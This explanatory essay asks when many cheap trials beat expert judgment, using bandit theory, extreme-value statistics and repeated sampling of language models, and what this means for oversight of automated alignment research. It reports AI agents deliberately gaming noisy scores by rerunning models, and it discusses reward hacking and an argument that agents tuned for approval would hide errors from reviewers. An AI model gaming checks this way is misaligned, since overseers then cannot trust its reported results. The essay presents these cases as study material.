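# When many cheap trials beat expert judgment, and what that means for oversight

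## What does it mean for many trials to beat expertise?

Much research is a search in which someone proposes candidate solutions to a problem, tests them and keeps the best. The candidates might be molecules, web page designs or ways of training a neural network. With a fixed budget, the searcher can pay for a few attempts that an expert has picked carefully, or for many cheap ones picked with hardly any care. Each attempt, once made and scored, is a trial. Either approach can win, depending on the problem, and statisticians have worked since the 1930s on mathematics that helps to tell which will.

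The question reached AI research in April 2026 with Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had set copies of Claude to work on one narrowly defined research problem, where they outscored two human researchers. Language models may lack research taste, the ability to tell before running an experiment which ideas are likely to work, but Anthropic suggested that "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of 'taste'". If models can run experiments very cheaply, they may find by brute force what a researcher with good taste would have found by judgment. Anthropic said the bottleneck in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend) could then move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. The technical report on the same work, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, says more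 bluntly that it is debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity" if the only measure of taste is how well the chosen directions turn out.

Others think taste matters more as AI research speeds up. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes taste as a multiplier on computing power, because a model that picks the right experiment learns more from the same hardware. The essay quotes AI 2027, a scenario forecast, which predicted that limits on hardware and waiting time would cause sharply diminishing returns unless experiment selection improved. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's suggestion depends on experiments that take few resources, while the essay is about a world where experiments are scarce. The importance of taste therefore depends largely on the resources each trial takes.

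### The bandit problem

The standard model for such decisions is the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces a slot machine with several arms, each with its own unknown average payout. Each pull returns a random amount around that average, so one pull is weak evidence of how good an arm is. The gambler has to divide a limited number of pulls between exploration (trying arms to learn their average payouts) and exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best so far). In research, an arm is usually one idea, and a pull is one test of it.

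The statistician Herbert Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, analyzed the smallest case, in which a player chooses between two coins of unknown bias and wins a dollar for every head. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can lose as much as 50 cents a toss, on average, compared with someone who knows which coin is better. A player who keeps the same coin after heads and switches after tails loses at most 17.2 cents a toss in the long run. Robbins then gave a better rule, under which the player tosses whichever coin has the higher average so far, except on a sparse set of tosses reserved in advance for each coin. The reserved tosses make up an ever smaller share of the total but never stop, so the player can't permanently abandon the better coin after an unlucky start, and the average loss per toss shrinks to zero. Lai and Siegmund (2018),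 in *Herbert Robbins*, a memoir of their former collaborator, describe this strategy as the prototype for a class of adaptive control rules in engineering.

*The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the problem back before Robbins to a 1933 paper by the Yale biostatistician William Thompson, who wanted doctors to use the results of a medical trial while it was still running. Robbins was apparently unaware of Thompson's work. The problem also grew out of Abraham Wald's wartime method for inspecting goods, in which the inspector checks items one at a time and may stop as soon as the evidence is good enough. Robbins credited Wald with the first significant contribution to the general theory of designing experiments in sequence. Jacko also quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle's story that the problem so drained Allied analysts during the war that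 someone proposed dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. The word "bandit" dates from 1956.

### Research as pure exploration

Robbins's gambler keeps the winnings from every toss, so tossing the worse coin loses money. Much research is structured differently, and *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates the difference with two examples. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the participants are ill, and those who get the worse treatment suffer for it. A cosmetics firm comparing formulas for a skin cream can measure moisturisation on volunteers for as long as the budget lasts and then sell one formula, so it matters little how the others performed.

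Each case has its own measure. Cumulative regret is the sum, over all pulls, of the gap between the best arm's average value and that of the arm pulled. Simple regret is the single gap μ* − μ_J, where μ* is the best arm's average value and μ_J is that of the arm finally recommended. Bandit theorists call the search for low simple regret "pure exploration."

The two goals conflict. Bubeck and his co-authors proved that the tighter a strategy's guarantee on cumulative regret, the worse its guarantee on simple regret must be. A gambler who wants to earn along the way should pull each inferior arm a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of the total pulls. Someone who cares only about the final choice, and wants the error to fall as fast as possible, should give every arm a fixed share of the pulls. In the long run, even equal allocation leads to better final choices than strategies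 built for earning, because its simple regret falls exponentially with the number of pulls, while theirs falls only as a power of it. But they also found that with few or moderately many pulls, strategies built for earning can still recommend better arms.

Most laboratory and computer research is closer to the skin cream example. A failed training run uses about as much computing time as a successful one, and it does no further harm once someone deletes it. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) similarly justifies studying pure exploration on the grounds that experimenters often have a fixed period in which to experiment and are unconcerned with losses during it. This is a large part of why running many trials can work. If every bad idea did further harm, trying a thousand of them to find one good one would do great damage. The reasoning applies less well where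 failures hurt someone, as in tests on patients or on a shop's paying customers.

Research also differs from the slot machines because there are always more ideas to try. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2015) studies a learner who can never try every arm even once. At each step the learner either pulls a familiar arm again or draws a new one from a reservoir, the distribution of values among untried ideas. The paper's example is the search for a single biomarker among more candidates than anyone could test. The learner must split one budget between drawing enough arms to include a good one and testing them enough to recognise it.

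### Two kinds of noise

Those two needs correspond to two kinds of randomness, which are easy to confuse because both show up as a spread of scores. Suppose a bakery wants a loaf that is still good to eat after a week, and it tests each recipe by pressing a gauge into a seven-day-old loaf to measure its softness.

Most recipes are mediocre, some are dreadful and a few are excellent. Trying many recipes is useful because of this variation, since a thousand recipes that all produced the same bread would be no more useful than one.

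The gauge also reads higher near the middle of the loaf than near the crust, so the same loaf can score well on one press and badly on the next. If the bakery tests 1,000 equally good recipes and the gauge's errors follow a bell curve, the top reading will still be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the bakery will have gained nothing. If instead the gauge is exact and the recipes differ along the same curve, the top reading will be about as high, but the bread really will be that much better. Anyone who sees only the list of scores cannot tell the two cases apart. Pressing the winning loaf a second time would help, since a lucky score tends to be followed by a lower one.

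The same problem arises when AI agents do research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception in small language models. They caution that their best agent score is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150. Some agents also exploited noise in the scores on purpose. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had run the same model again in the hope of a better score.

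Robbins had described a human version in 1952. A statistical test might give a false positive one time in a thousand when the experimenter fixes the sample size beforehand. But an experimenter who keeps collecting data until the result is significant is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is no real effect. Robbins imagined an unscrupulous experimenter fooling an unwary statistician this way, and noted that "the two are often the same person".

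### When the score is the wrong target

So far, the gauge has been unreliable but has measured roughly the right thing. A worse problem is that the bakery wants good bread but the gauge measures softness. The softness reading is a proxy score, the number a search maximises in place of what people want. The gauge and the rule for accepting a loaf together make up the verifier. In other fields, the verifier may be a suite of software tests, a program that checks proofs, a laboratory assay or another AI model.

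Suppose one of the thousand recipes uses so much water that the loaf never sets. It is still soft after a week, but only because it is paste. Scoring well on the proxy without doing what was meant is called specification gaming, or, by many authors, reward hacking. It doesn't require cunning. A recipe generator that shuffles quantities at random will produce paste sooner or later, and the paste will rank first on the gauge.

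Repeating a test exposes noise but not gaming. Pressing the gauge in again exposes a loaf that scored well by luck, but the paste will keep scoring well however many times it is pressed. The bakery catches the paste by adding a different kind of test, such as eating a slice.

### Four jobs an expert may do

An expert may be doing any of four jobs, so "volume beats expertise" is too coarse to be true or false. In the bakery, a master baker might decide which ingredients, ovens and methods are allowed, which defines the search space, the set of candidates the search can propose. The baker might also write the recipes, choose which ones to bake, or judge the bread.

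The case for volume looks strongest in writing recipes. Chen and his colleagues started 30 agent runs from ideas written by experienced human researchers and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups ended up with similar scores, but both had human knowledge to draw on, since all the agents read the same survey of existing research before they began. On one of the faults, agents without the survey closed 20.7 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29.4 percent for agents with it. That comparison rests on a single run in each condition, so it only tentatively suggests that agents can do without an expert's particular suggestion more easily than without the field's accumulated knowledge of what is worth trying.

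"Taste" usually means skill at choosing what to test, and experts may be worse at this than their reputation suggests. *TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, asked AI safety researchers to compare research proposals written by a model. Before any discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal about 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. On 92 pairs picked because a researcher had a strong and confident preference, the estimate for experts was 77 percent, and the best AI model reached 60 percent. These figures measure agreement, and nobody carried out the proposals, so the experts may agree and still be wrong about which would have worked. A searcher with cheap trials can test everything instead of choosing, but when trials are expensive, it has to choose, and being modestly better at it may matter a lot.

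Running many trials makes judging harder, because there is more to judge and because the selected winner is more likely to have a flaw that the judge missed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes this argument about research by AI agents. If agents optimise their work for human approval, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. An abstract published by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. But Wen and colleagues report that, for now, they spend far less time understanding and checking their agents' solutions than they would have spent thinking of them. They chose their problem partly because it had a numerical score, so their experience is reassuring about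 problems of that kind but weak evidence about fuzzy ones.

Anthropic's remark looks more modest in this light. Many trials may replace taste in proposing and choosing ideas, but Anthropic expects the bottleneck to move to evaluation, which amounts to conceding that they do not replace judgment of the results. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, went further in the newsletter Import AI (2026), writing that the only meaningful human role in the work had been coming up with research directions. That seems wrong, because people had also picked a problem with a single objective score, built the test, and thrown out the entries that gamed it.

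### Equal cost, not equal numbers

A useful comparison between expertise and many trials holds total cost equal and lets the number of trials differ, because ten ideas from a good researcher are usually better than ten from a careless one. Total cost has to include proposing, testing and judging each idea, as well as building the verifier. The verifier is a fixed cost, so its share per trial falls as the number of trials grows.

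Chen and his colleagues estimate that an agent's model use costs roughly $4 an hour, while they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Suppose a human and an agent each take an hour to produce an idea. If testing and judging are free, the price of one human idea buys about 37 from the agent. If an expert at the same wage must spend fifteen minutes checking each result, the ratio drops to about 4.5. If every idea also needs a $1,000 laboratory assay, the ratio falls below 1.2.

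## How many cheap tries equal one expert try?

Whether 37 agent ideas are worth buying for the price of one human idea depends on how much worse the agent's ideas are. In simple cases, a short calculation gives the answer if we assume that the verifier never makes a mistake. Real verifiers give noisy scores and sometimes reward the wrong thing, so the calculation gives an upper limit on the benefit of trying many ideas.

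### When each try passes or fails

Let p_E be the chance that an expert's try solves the problem, and p_C the chance that a cheap try does. Suppose also that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. Then k expert tries all fail with probability (1 − p_E)^k, and n cheap tries all fail with probability (1 − p_C)^n. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the break-even number of cheap tries:

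n = k ln(1 − p_E) / ln(1 − p_C)

An expert who succeeds 30 percent of the time and gets three tries will fail all three with probability 0.7³, or 34 percent, which leaves a 66 percent chance of at least one success. If a cheap try succeeds 1 percent of the time, it takes 107 of them to match that, or about 35 for each expert try. Cheap tries are therefore better value when an expert try costs more than about 35 times as much. The ratio stays the same however many tries the expert gets.

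It takes more than 30 cheap tries, each with a 1 percent chance of success, to match one expert try with a 30 percent chance, because a batch of cheap tries sometimes succeeds twice and the second success adds nothing.

Thirty-seven agent ideas with a 1 percent chance each would narrowly beat one human idea with a 30 percent chance. Once the cost of human checking cuts the number to 4.5, each would need a chance of nearly 8 percent to match the human idea. If every idea also needs a $1,000 assay, each would need a chance of about 27 percent, almost as high as the human idea's. Matching an expert who succeeds 90 percent of the time takes 229 of the 1 percent tries, matching one who succeeds 99 percent of the time takes 458, and no number of them matches an expert who never fails.

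In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave AI models real software bugs to fix and checked the fixes with each project's own tests. Five tries per bug by a cheap model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed 29.6 percent of the bugs at a total cost of $10.80, while one try per bug by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7 percent and cost $51. Those models are long obsolete, but repeated tries still produce similar results with newer ones. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 solved 38 percent of the problems at least once in ten runs, which equalled the score of the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

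### When the best score counts

In many tasks, answers vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. The searcher draws n ideas from the reservoir and keeps the best, so the number to compare with the expert's single try is the expected quality of the best of n draws.

If the values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and are measured in standard deviations from the average, the expected maximum of n draws is n∫xφ(x)Φ(x)^(n−1)dx. For x to be the highest value, one of the n draws has to land there, with density φ(x), and each of the others has to fall below it, with probability Φ(x). *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler formula, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4, which works for up to 100 million draws and whose double logarithm reflects how slowly the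 maximum grows.

The best of three tries is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If an expert's ideas are typically one standard deviation better than the cheap ones, the expert's best of three averages about 1.85 standard deviations above the cheap mean, and matching it takes about 20 cheap tries. If the expert's advantage is two standard deviations, it takes about 270, and if it is three, nearly 10,000.

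When the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the exchange rate also depends on the size of the search, and expert judgment becomes more valuable as the search grows. With an advantage of one standard deviation, an expert draw is worth about 7 cheap ones if the expert makes three draws, 17 if the expert makes 30, and 37 if the expert makes 300. This happens because a bell curve thins out so quickly that very good cheap ideas become much rarer than equally good expert ones.

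A source of ideas that is worse on average can still be the better one to search if its ideas vary more in quality. If the cheap ideas vary 1.5 times as much as the expert's, 6 of them match three of the expert's, compared with 20 when both vary equally.

### Heavy tails

Making many tries helps less when the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution than when the distribution has a heavier tail. In some fields the best idea is worth many times more than the tenth best, and the tail index, γ, measures how heavy the tail is. Beyond some high value, the chance that a draw exceeds t falls in proportion to t^(−1/γ). If γ is 0.4, doubling t makes exceeding it about 5.7 times less likely. The normal distribution's tail falls faster than any such power, so its tail index is zero.

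Going from 100 draws to 10,000 raises the expected maximum of a normal distribution from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above the average, a factor of about 1.5. For a distribution with a tail index of 0.4, the same increase in draws multiplies the expected maximum by about 6.3. The second figure follows from a rule in *Economies of Extremes* (de Treville, Petty and Wager, 2014) that making α times as many draws multiplies the expected maximum by α^γ, where γ is the tail index. The rule applies when γ is between 0 and 1, and it is exact only in the limit of a very large number of draws.

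To see how it does with smaller numbers, they simulated two distributions, both with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. One was normal and the other had a tail index of 0.3.

| Draws | Average best value, normal | Average best value, tail index 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.39 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 2.06 |
| 400 | 1.59 | 2.79 |
| 3,200 | 1.71 | 4.65 |

Under the rule, each doubling of the number of tries should add 23 percent to the heavy-tailed maximum. In the simulation, the first doublings added 14 percent and the last added 20 percent, so the rule overstates the gain from doubling most when the search is small.

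The main application was a European venture-capital firm. Over 11 years it received 3,631 proposals and found about 766 interesting enough to evaluate. Its staff were too busy to evaluate 66 of those, so they evaluated about 700 and invested in 35. With a tail index of 0.4, evaluating 9 percent more deals should raise the value of the best 35 by about 3.5 percent. For an average American fund of $151 million, that would be worth $5.3 million and cost less than $500,000 in extra salaries. Almost all of the gain would come from a few deals. In one simulated example, the extra evaluations replaced only 3 of the 35 investments.

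The weak point is the tail index, γ. De Treville and her co-authors didn't know what the firm's deals were worth, so they estimated γ from the proceeds of 2,037 American IPOs. That sample leaves out every company that never went public, and they offer it only as a rough guide. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the extra evaluations would pay for themselves even if γ were 0.2.

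They also asked what happens if the extra deals are worse than the ones already evaluated. If the tail index is the same but exceptional deals are a quarter as common, four extra draws count as one. The number of cheap ideas needed to match one expert idea therefore doesn't rise as the search grows, whereas with a bell curve it does. If expert ideas are worth twice as much as cheap ones across the board and the tail index is 0.4, an expert draw is worth about 5.7 cheap draws in any large search. Heavy tails favour volume because extra draws add more and a modest expert advantage takes fewer draws to match.

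### How many tests to pay for

Even when many cheap tries beat one expert try, at some point another try costs more than it adds. Dahan and Mendelson (2001), in *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, calculated that point for a firm that tests many product designs at once and sells the most profitable one. Each test costs c, and a scale parameter b describes how widely profits vary.

With light tails, the best number of tests is b/c. In the distribution they use for this case, the expected best profit grows as b ln n, so the nth test adds about b/n, and testing stops paying when b/n falls to c. For heavy tails, de Treville and colleagues report their formula, which in terms of the tail index is

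n = [(bγ/c) Γ(1 − γ)]^(1/(1 − γ))

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. It follows in the same way from a best profit that grows as n^γ.

Suppose b is $100,000 and a test costs $1,000. With light tails the firm should run 100 tests, and with a tail index of 0.4 it should run about 900. These numbers are only loosely comparable, because b doesn't mean quite the same thing in both distributions. If a test's cost falls to $100, the firm should run 1,000 tests with light tails, still spending $100,000. With a tail index of 0.4 it should run about 42,000, and its spending should rise from about $900,000 to $4.2 million. So when AI makes trials cheaper, fields with heavy tails should spend more on them in total, while fields with light tails should run more trials for the same money.

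### Repeated sampling in language models

Language models are convenient for testing this because a researcher can ask one the same question thousands of times. The usual measure is coverage, the share of problems that at least one try solves. Brown and colleagues showed in 2024 that coverage keeps rising as the number of tries grows 10,000-fold. On the software bugs, coverage for DeepSeek's model rose from 15.9 percent with one try to 56 percent with 250. On a set of competitive programming problems, coverage for Gemma-2B, a very small model, rose from 0.02 percent with one try to 7.1 percent with 10,000.

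Those gains are far smaller than the break-even calculation would suggest. If every bug had a 15.9 percent chance of being fixed on each try, five tries would have fixed 58 percent of them, but they fixed only 29.6 percent. If every programming problem had a 0.02 percent chance of being solved on each try, 10,000 tries by Gemma-2B would have solved 86 percent.

The error is using one success rate for every problem. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that if success rates vary, a calculation from the average rate always overstates what repeated tries will achieve. Easy problems raise the average but need few tries, and extra tries on a problem the model has already solved add nothing to coverage.

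Variation in difficulty also explains the shape of the curve. In Brown's data and in a separate study of jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests that it should refuse), the shortfall from full success shrank as a power law, roughly k^(−b) after k tries. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this is odd, because on any single problem with success rate p, the chance that every try fails is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. When they checked 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts individually, each followed the exponential.

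The power law appears only in the average, and a few very hard problems produce it. Suppose that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After k tries, the average share of problems still unsolved is 1/(k + 1), so halving it always takes about double the total number of tries. By contrast, for a single problem with a 50 percent success rate, one more try halves the chance of failure. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of success rates p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). The more problems are nearly impossible, the smaller b is. At b = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many tries. This also explains why Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, showed no power law under jailbreaking. Every prompt eventually worked on it, so there was no tail of very hard ones.

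The break-even formula therefore needs p_C for the specific problem, and a benchmark average will overstate how well cheap tries do. Measuring a very small p_C takes many samples, so people extrapolate from fewer. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that the common method, fitting a straight line to the early results on logarithmic axes, predicts badly, partly because the slope of the curve can change later. Their alternative fits a distribution of problem difficulty directly to the counts of successes and failures, and allocates more samples to the hardest problems.

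### Shared blind spots

When p_C is zero, the formula divides by zero and no number of cheap tries is enough. p_C is zero if the solution lies outside the search space, or if every try starts from the same mistaken assumption.

If the cheap tries' 1 percent success rate is an average of 2 percent on half of all problems and zero on the other half, then 107 tries solve 44 percent of problems, not the 66 percent the simple formula gave, and no number of tries can solve more than 50 percent. The expert's 30 percent may be a similar average. After 107 failures on a problem, the chance that it belongs to the half that cheap tries never solve has risen from 50 to 90 percent, so it is probably worth paying for an expert, or for anyone else who doesn't fail on the same problems.

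In practice it is hard to tell whether a model has no chance of solving a problem or a very small one. Brown and colleagues made 10,000 tries at each programming problem with Pythia, a family of older models, and solved none. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that over 32 runs, the share of problems OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved at least once rose from 29 to 46 percent, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Epoch AI then picked ten unsolved problems at random and tried each another 100 times without success. Those failures don't prove that GPT-5 can't solve them. Epoch AI points out that if a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it needs about 709 tries for an even chance of success.

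Using different models helped less than one might hope. Together, all the runs that Epoch AI had collected from several developers' models solved 57 percent of the problems, and GPT-5's 32 runs contributed only one problem that no other model had solved. The exception was ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, with 14 such problems. Epoch AI guessed that those models would solve less than 70 percent even with unlimited tries. Newer models had reached 94 percent by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). GPT-5 probably could not have reached that score with more tries.

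Statisticians have a standard correction for overlapping evidence. If the results of n tries have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent tries for estimating an average, and never more than 1/ρ. Bay and Yearick cite an experiment with nine different AI judges whose errors had a correlation of about 0.39, so the nine were worth about two independent votes.

This limit doesn't apply directly to a search, which needs only one success. Bay and Yearick calculate that 10,000 tries per problem by one Llama model on school mathematics revealed about as much about its average accuracy as two independent tries would. But those tries included a correct answer to almost every problem. A search fails when the success rate on a problem is near zero, and the remedy is to change which answers the model can propose. Web search did that for ChatGPT Agent. *MOOSE-Star*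 (2026), which is about generating scientific hypotheses, takes a similar approach. Its method searches a fixed collection of possible inspirations and then builds a hypothesis around the one it finds, rather than sampling hypotheses blindly.

### Learning between tries

So far, it hasn't mattered whether the tries happen all at once or one after another. But a searcher who makes them one after another can stop at the first success and use each failure to choose the next try.

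Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, calculated the value of stopping early. In their model, exactly one of N designs is right, and testing a design shows for certain whether it is right. Each test costs c, and each round of tests adds a delay that costs d. Between the extremes of testing everything at once and testing one design at a time, the best number of rounds is √(¼ + 2cN/d) − ½, with the most likely designs tested first.

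Suppose 100 designs are equally likely to be the one that works, and each round of testing adds a delay that costs as much as ten tests. The best plan is to test 40, then 30, 20 and 10, stopping after the round that finds the working design. Its expected cost equals that of 85 tests, compared with 110 for testing everything at once and about 555 for testing one at a time, where nearly all the cost comes from waiting. Cheaper tests favour larger rounds, and faster tests favour smaller ones. AI can make tests both cheaper and faster, so it doesn't automatically favour running everything in parallel. The effect of test errors is less clear. They favour parallel testing according to the 1999 manuscript, but do the reverse according to the abstract of the published version, Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001).

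This model assumes that a failure rules out one design and gives no other information, but failures often give much more. Loch and colleagues repeat Herbert Simon's example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need, on average, about half of the 100^10 possibilities, which is far more than anyone could try. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve one dial at a time and needs about 500 tries.

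A problem resembles the faulty safe when partial progress is visible. Loch and colleagues describe possible solutions as a landscape whose height is their quality. If the landscape is flat except at the answer, a failed try gives no information about where to look next, so the searcher loses little by running tries in parallel. If it is a single smooth hill, each step shows which direction leads to better solutions. They suggest this is why engineers working on well-understood problems tend to test in sequence, while the early search for drugs against a disease such as Alzheimer's is more parallel.

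Results from AISI suggest that how much AI models gain from feedback varies widely by task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 submit up to 999 answers in a run. In half the runs, the model learned how each answer had scored. In the other half, it learned only that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting added 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without. On a software benchmark, it added 16 with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, in mathematics, medicine and command-line tasks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success. Most of the feedback was only that an answer was wrong, which gives a model a reason to keep trying but little idea what to try next.

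## How should a fixed budget be split between new ideas and repeat tests?

The calculations so far assumed that one test shows exactly how good an idea is. Most real tests are noisy. If the errors average out to zero, repeating a test and averaging the results brings the estimate closer to the truth, but each repeat takes the place of a test of a new idea.

Suppose the bakery can make 100 presses with its gauge. The quality of its recipes follows a bell curve, and the error in a single press has the same standard deviation as recipe quality. If the bakery presses 100 recipes once each and keeps the top scorer, the winner is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical recipe. Pressing ten recipes ten times each gives only 1.47, because a batch that small rarely contains an excellent recipe. The best equal split is about 50 recipes with two presses each, which gives 1.84.

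These figures come from the formula e_K/√(1 + r²/m), where e_K is the expected maximum of K recipes, m is the number of presses per recipe, and r is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the recipes. If r rises to 3, the bakery should try only about 14 recipes and press each seven times. If r stays at 1 but developing each new recipe uses as much of the budget as four presses, it should try about 14 recipes and press each three times.

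An equal split is wasteful, though, because a few tests are enough to rule out most bad recipes. A bakery that checks results as they come in can use its remaining tests on the recipes that still look promising.

### How rare the near-best ideas are

Carpentier and Valko worked out how well such a searcher can do with n measurements and an unlimited supply of ideas. They assume that values have a ceiling, μ*, as a score out of 100 does. The answer depends on how many ideas lie just below the ceiling, which they describe with a parameter β. The chance that a new idea's value is within ε of μ* is about ε^β.

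The higher β is, the rarer near-best ideas are. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, β = 1, and one new idea in 10 lies within 0.1 of the best. If β = 3, only one in 1,000 does.

Carpentier and Valko proved that, for any algorithm, there are reservoirs on which its simple regret shrinks no faster than n^(−1/2) when β is below 2, and no faster than n^(−1/β) when β is above 2. Showing that an arm is worse than the best by a gap Δ takes about 1/Δ² measurements, so halving the gap quadruples the measurements needed per arm. It also makes arms within that gap of the best 2^β times rarer. These two factors are equal at β = 2, which is why the rate changes there. When β is below 2, the extra measurements outweigh the rarity and most of the budget goes on telling apart the few arms near the top, whereas when β is above 2, most of it goes on giving a few measurements each to many poor arms.

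With 10,000 measurements, and ignoring constants, the results are as follows.

| β | New arms to draw | Lower bound on the final gap | Budget increase that halves the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 4 times |
| 3 | about 1,100 | 0.05 | 8 times |
| 4 | about 1,100 | 0.10 | 16 times |

The 100 arms come from n^(β/2), and the 1,100 from n/log n. When good ideas are rare, the searcher has to draw about ten times as many arms, can measure each one only about nine times, and still ends up further from the best.

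An expert's ideas help more when β is above 2. Suppose they are ten times as likely as non-expert ideas to land close to the ceiling. If β is below 2, this advantage hardly improves the final result of a large search, because good ideas are easy to find anyway and the hard part is telling them apart. If β is above 2, the final gap to the ceiling depends on the number of measurements multiplied by the density of good ideas, so the expert helps as much as a tenfold increase in budget. An expert who could lower β itself would help even more. At β = 3, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about a million measurements, compared with 10,000 at β = 1.

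*Bandits with many optimal arms*, by de Heide, Cheshire and colleagues (2021), treats a simpler case. A share p* of the arms, or ideas, are equally good, and every other arm is worse by at least Δ. With a budget of T measurements, the chance of recommending a bad arm can fall no faster than about exp(−cTΔ²p*), where c is a constant. Doubling the share of good ideas therefore lowers this limit as much as doubling the budget, and doubling the gap between good and bad ideas lowers it as much as quadrupling the budget.

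The number of repeat tests needed also depends on the type of test. Suppose each test is pass or fail, and a perfect idea always passes. Near-perfect ideas then fail so rarely that their results have very little noise. Carpentier and Valko found that the gap can then shrink at a rate of about 1/n when β is 1 or less, and about n^(−1/β) when β is higher. At β = 1, 10,000 measurements could in principle bring the searcher within about 0.0001 of the best, instead of 0.01. A searcher needs far fewer repeat tests with a verifier that never fails a perfect solution than with one that gives it a noisy grade.

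### Deciding what to measure next

Carpentier and Valko's algorithm, SiRI (short for Simple Regret for Infinitely Many Armed Bandits), comes close to these limits. It works as follows:

1. Draw about n^(β/2) new arms if β is below 2, or about n/log n if it is above 2, and test each one once.
2. Score every arm by its average result so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the arm accumulates tests.
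3. Take the arm with the highest score and double its total number of tests.
4. Recalculate the scores and repeat step 3 until the budget runs out.
5. Recommend the arm with the most tests.

The bonus helps an arm with an unlucky first result get tested again. An arm with a lucky first result also gets more tests, which usually bring its average back down. Recommending the arm with the most tests, rather than the highest average, protects the searcher from choosing an arm that did well on only two or three tests.

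SiRI closely resembles algorithms that maximise total reward during the trials. It differs mainly in drawing more arms, because it can spend its whole budget exploring. In Carpentier and Valko's simulations, an algorithm built to minimise cumulative regret did well at β = 1 and much worse at β = 3.

Their algorithm spends about √n measurements estimating β, because hardly anyone knows it in advance. With a budget of 10,000, that means testing 10 arms 10 times each and counting how many score close to the top. They prove that this does little harm when n is very large, and it did no visible harm in a simulation with β = 1. But 10 arms can't reveal much about ideas that turn up once in a thousand draws. The algorithm adds a safety margin to its estimate of β, which pushes it towards drawing too many arms instead of too few.

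De Heide and colleagues developed an algorithm for finding a good arm that comes close to the best possible error rate without being given p* or Δ. They also proved that no algorithm for cumulative regret can adapt to an unknown p* in this way, so not knowing p* does less harm when only the final choice matters.

### Sequential halving

Karnin, Koren and Somekh proposed a simpler rule in 2013, called sequential halving. The searcher divides the budget equally among several rounds. In each round, the searcher tests every surviving idea the same number of times, then drops the worse half. The searcher needs no uncertainty bonus and no estimate of how much the ideas differ in quality.

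Suppose the bakery has eight recipes and 240 presses. The best recipe has a true softness of 60, the runner-up 57 and the other six 50, and the error in one press has a standard deviation of 10. Three rounds of 80 presses go like this:

| Round | Recipes left | New presses per recipe | Total presses per recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 2 | 40 | 70 |

With an equal split, each recipe would get 30 presses, and the bakery would choose the wrong recipe about 12 percent of the time, nearly always the runner-up. With sequential halving, the two finalists would get 70 presses each, and the error rate would fall to about 4 percent if the bakery averaged all of each recipe's readings.

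Dropping half the recipes after ten noisy presses is unlikely to eliminate the best one. It only has to finish in the top half to survive the first round, and the chance that it doesn't is less than half a percent. The advantage of halving over an equal split grows with the number of ideas. With 128 ideas and 10,000 tests, an equal split gives each idea 78 tests, while seven rounds of halving give each of the two finalists about 1,400.

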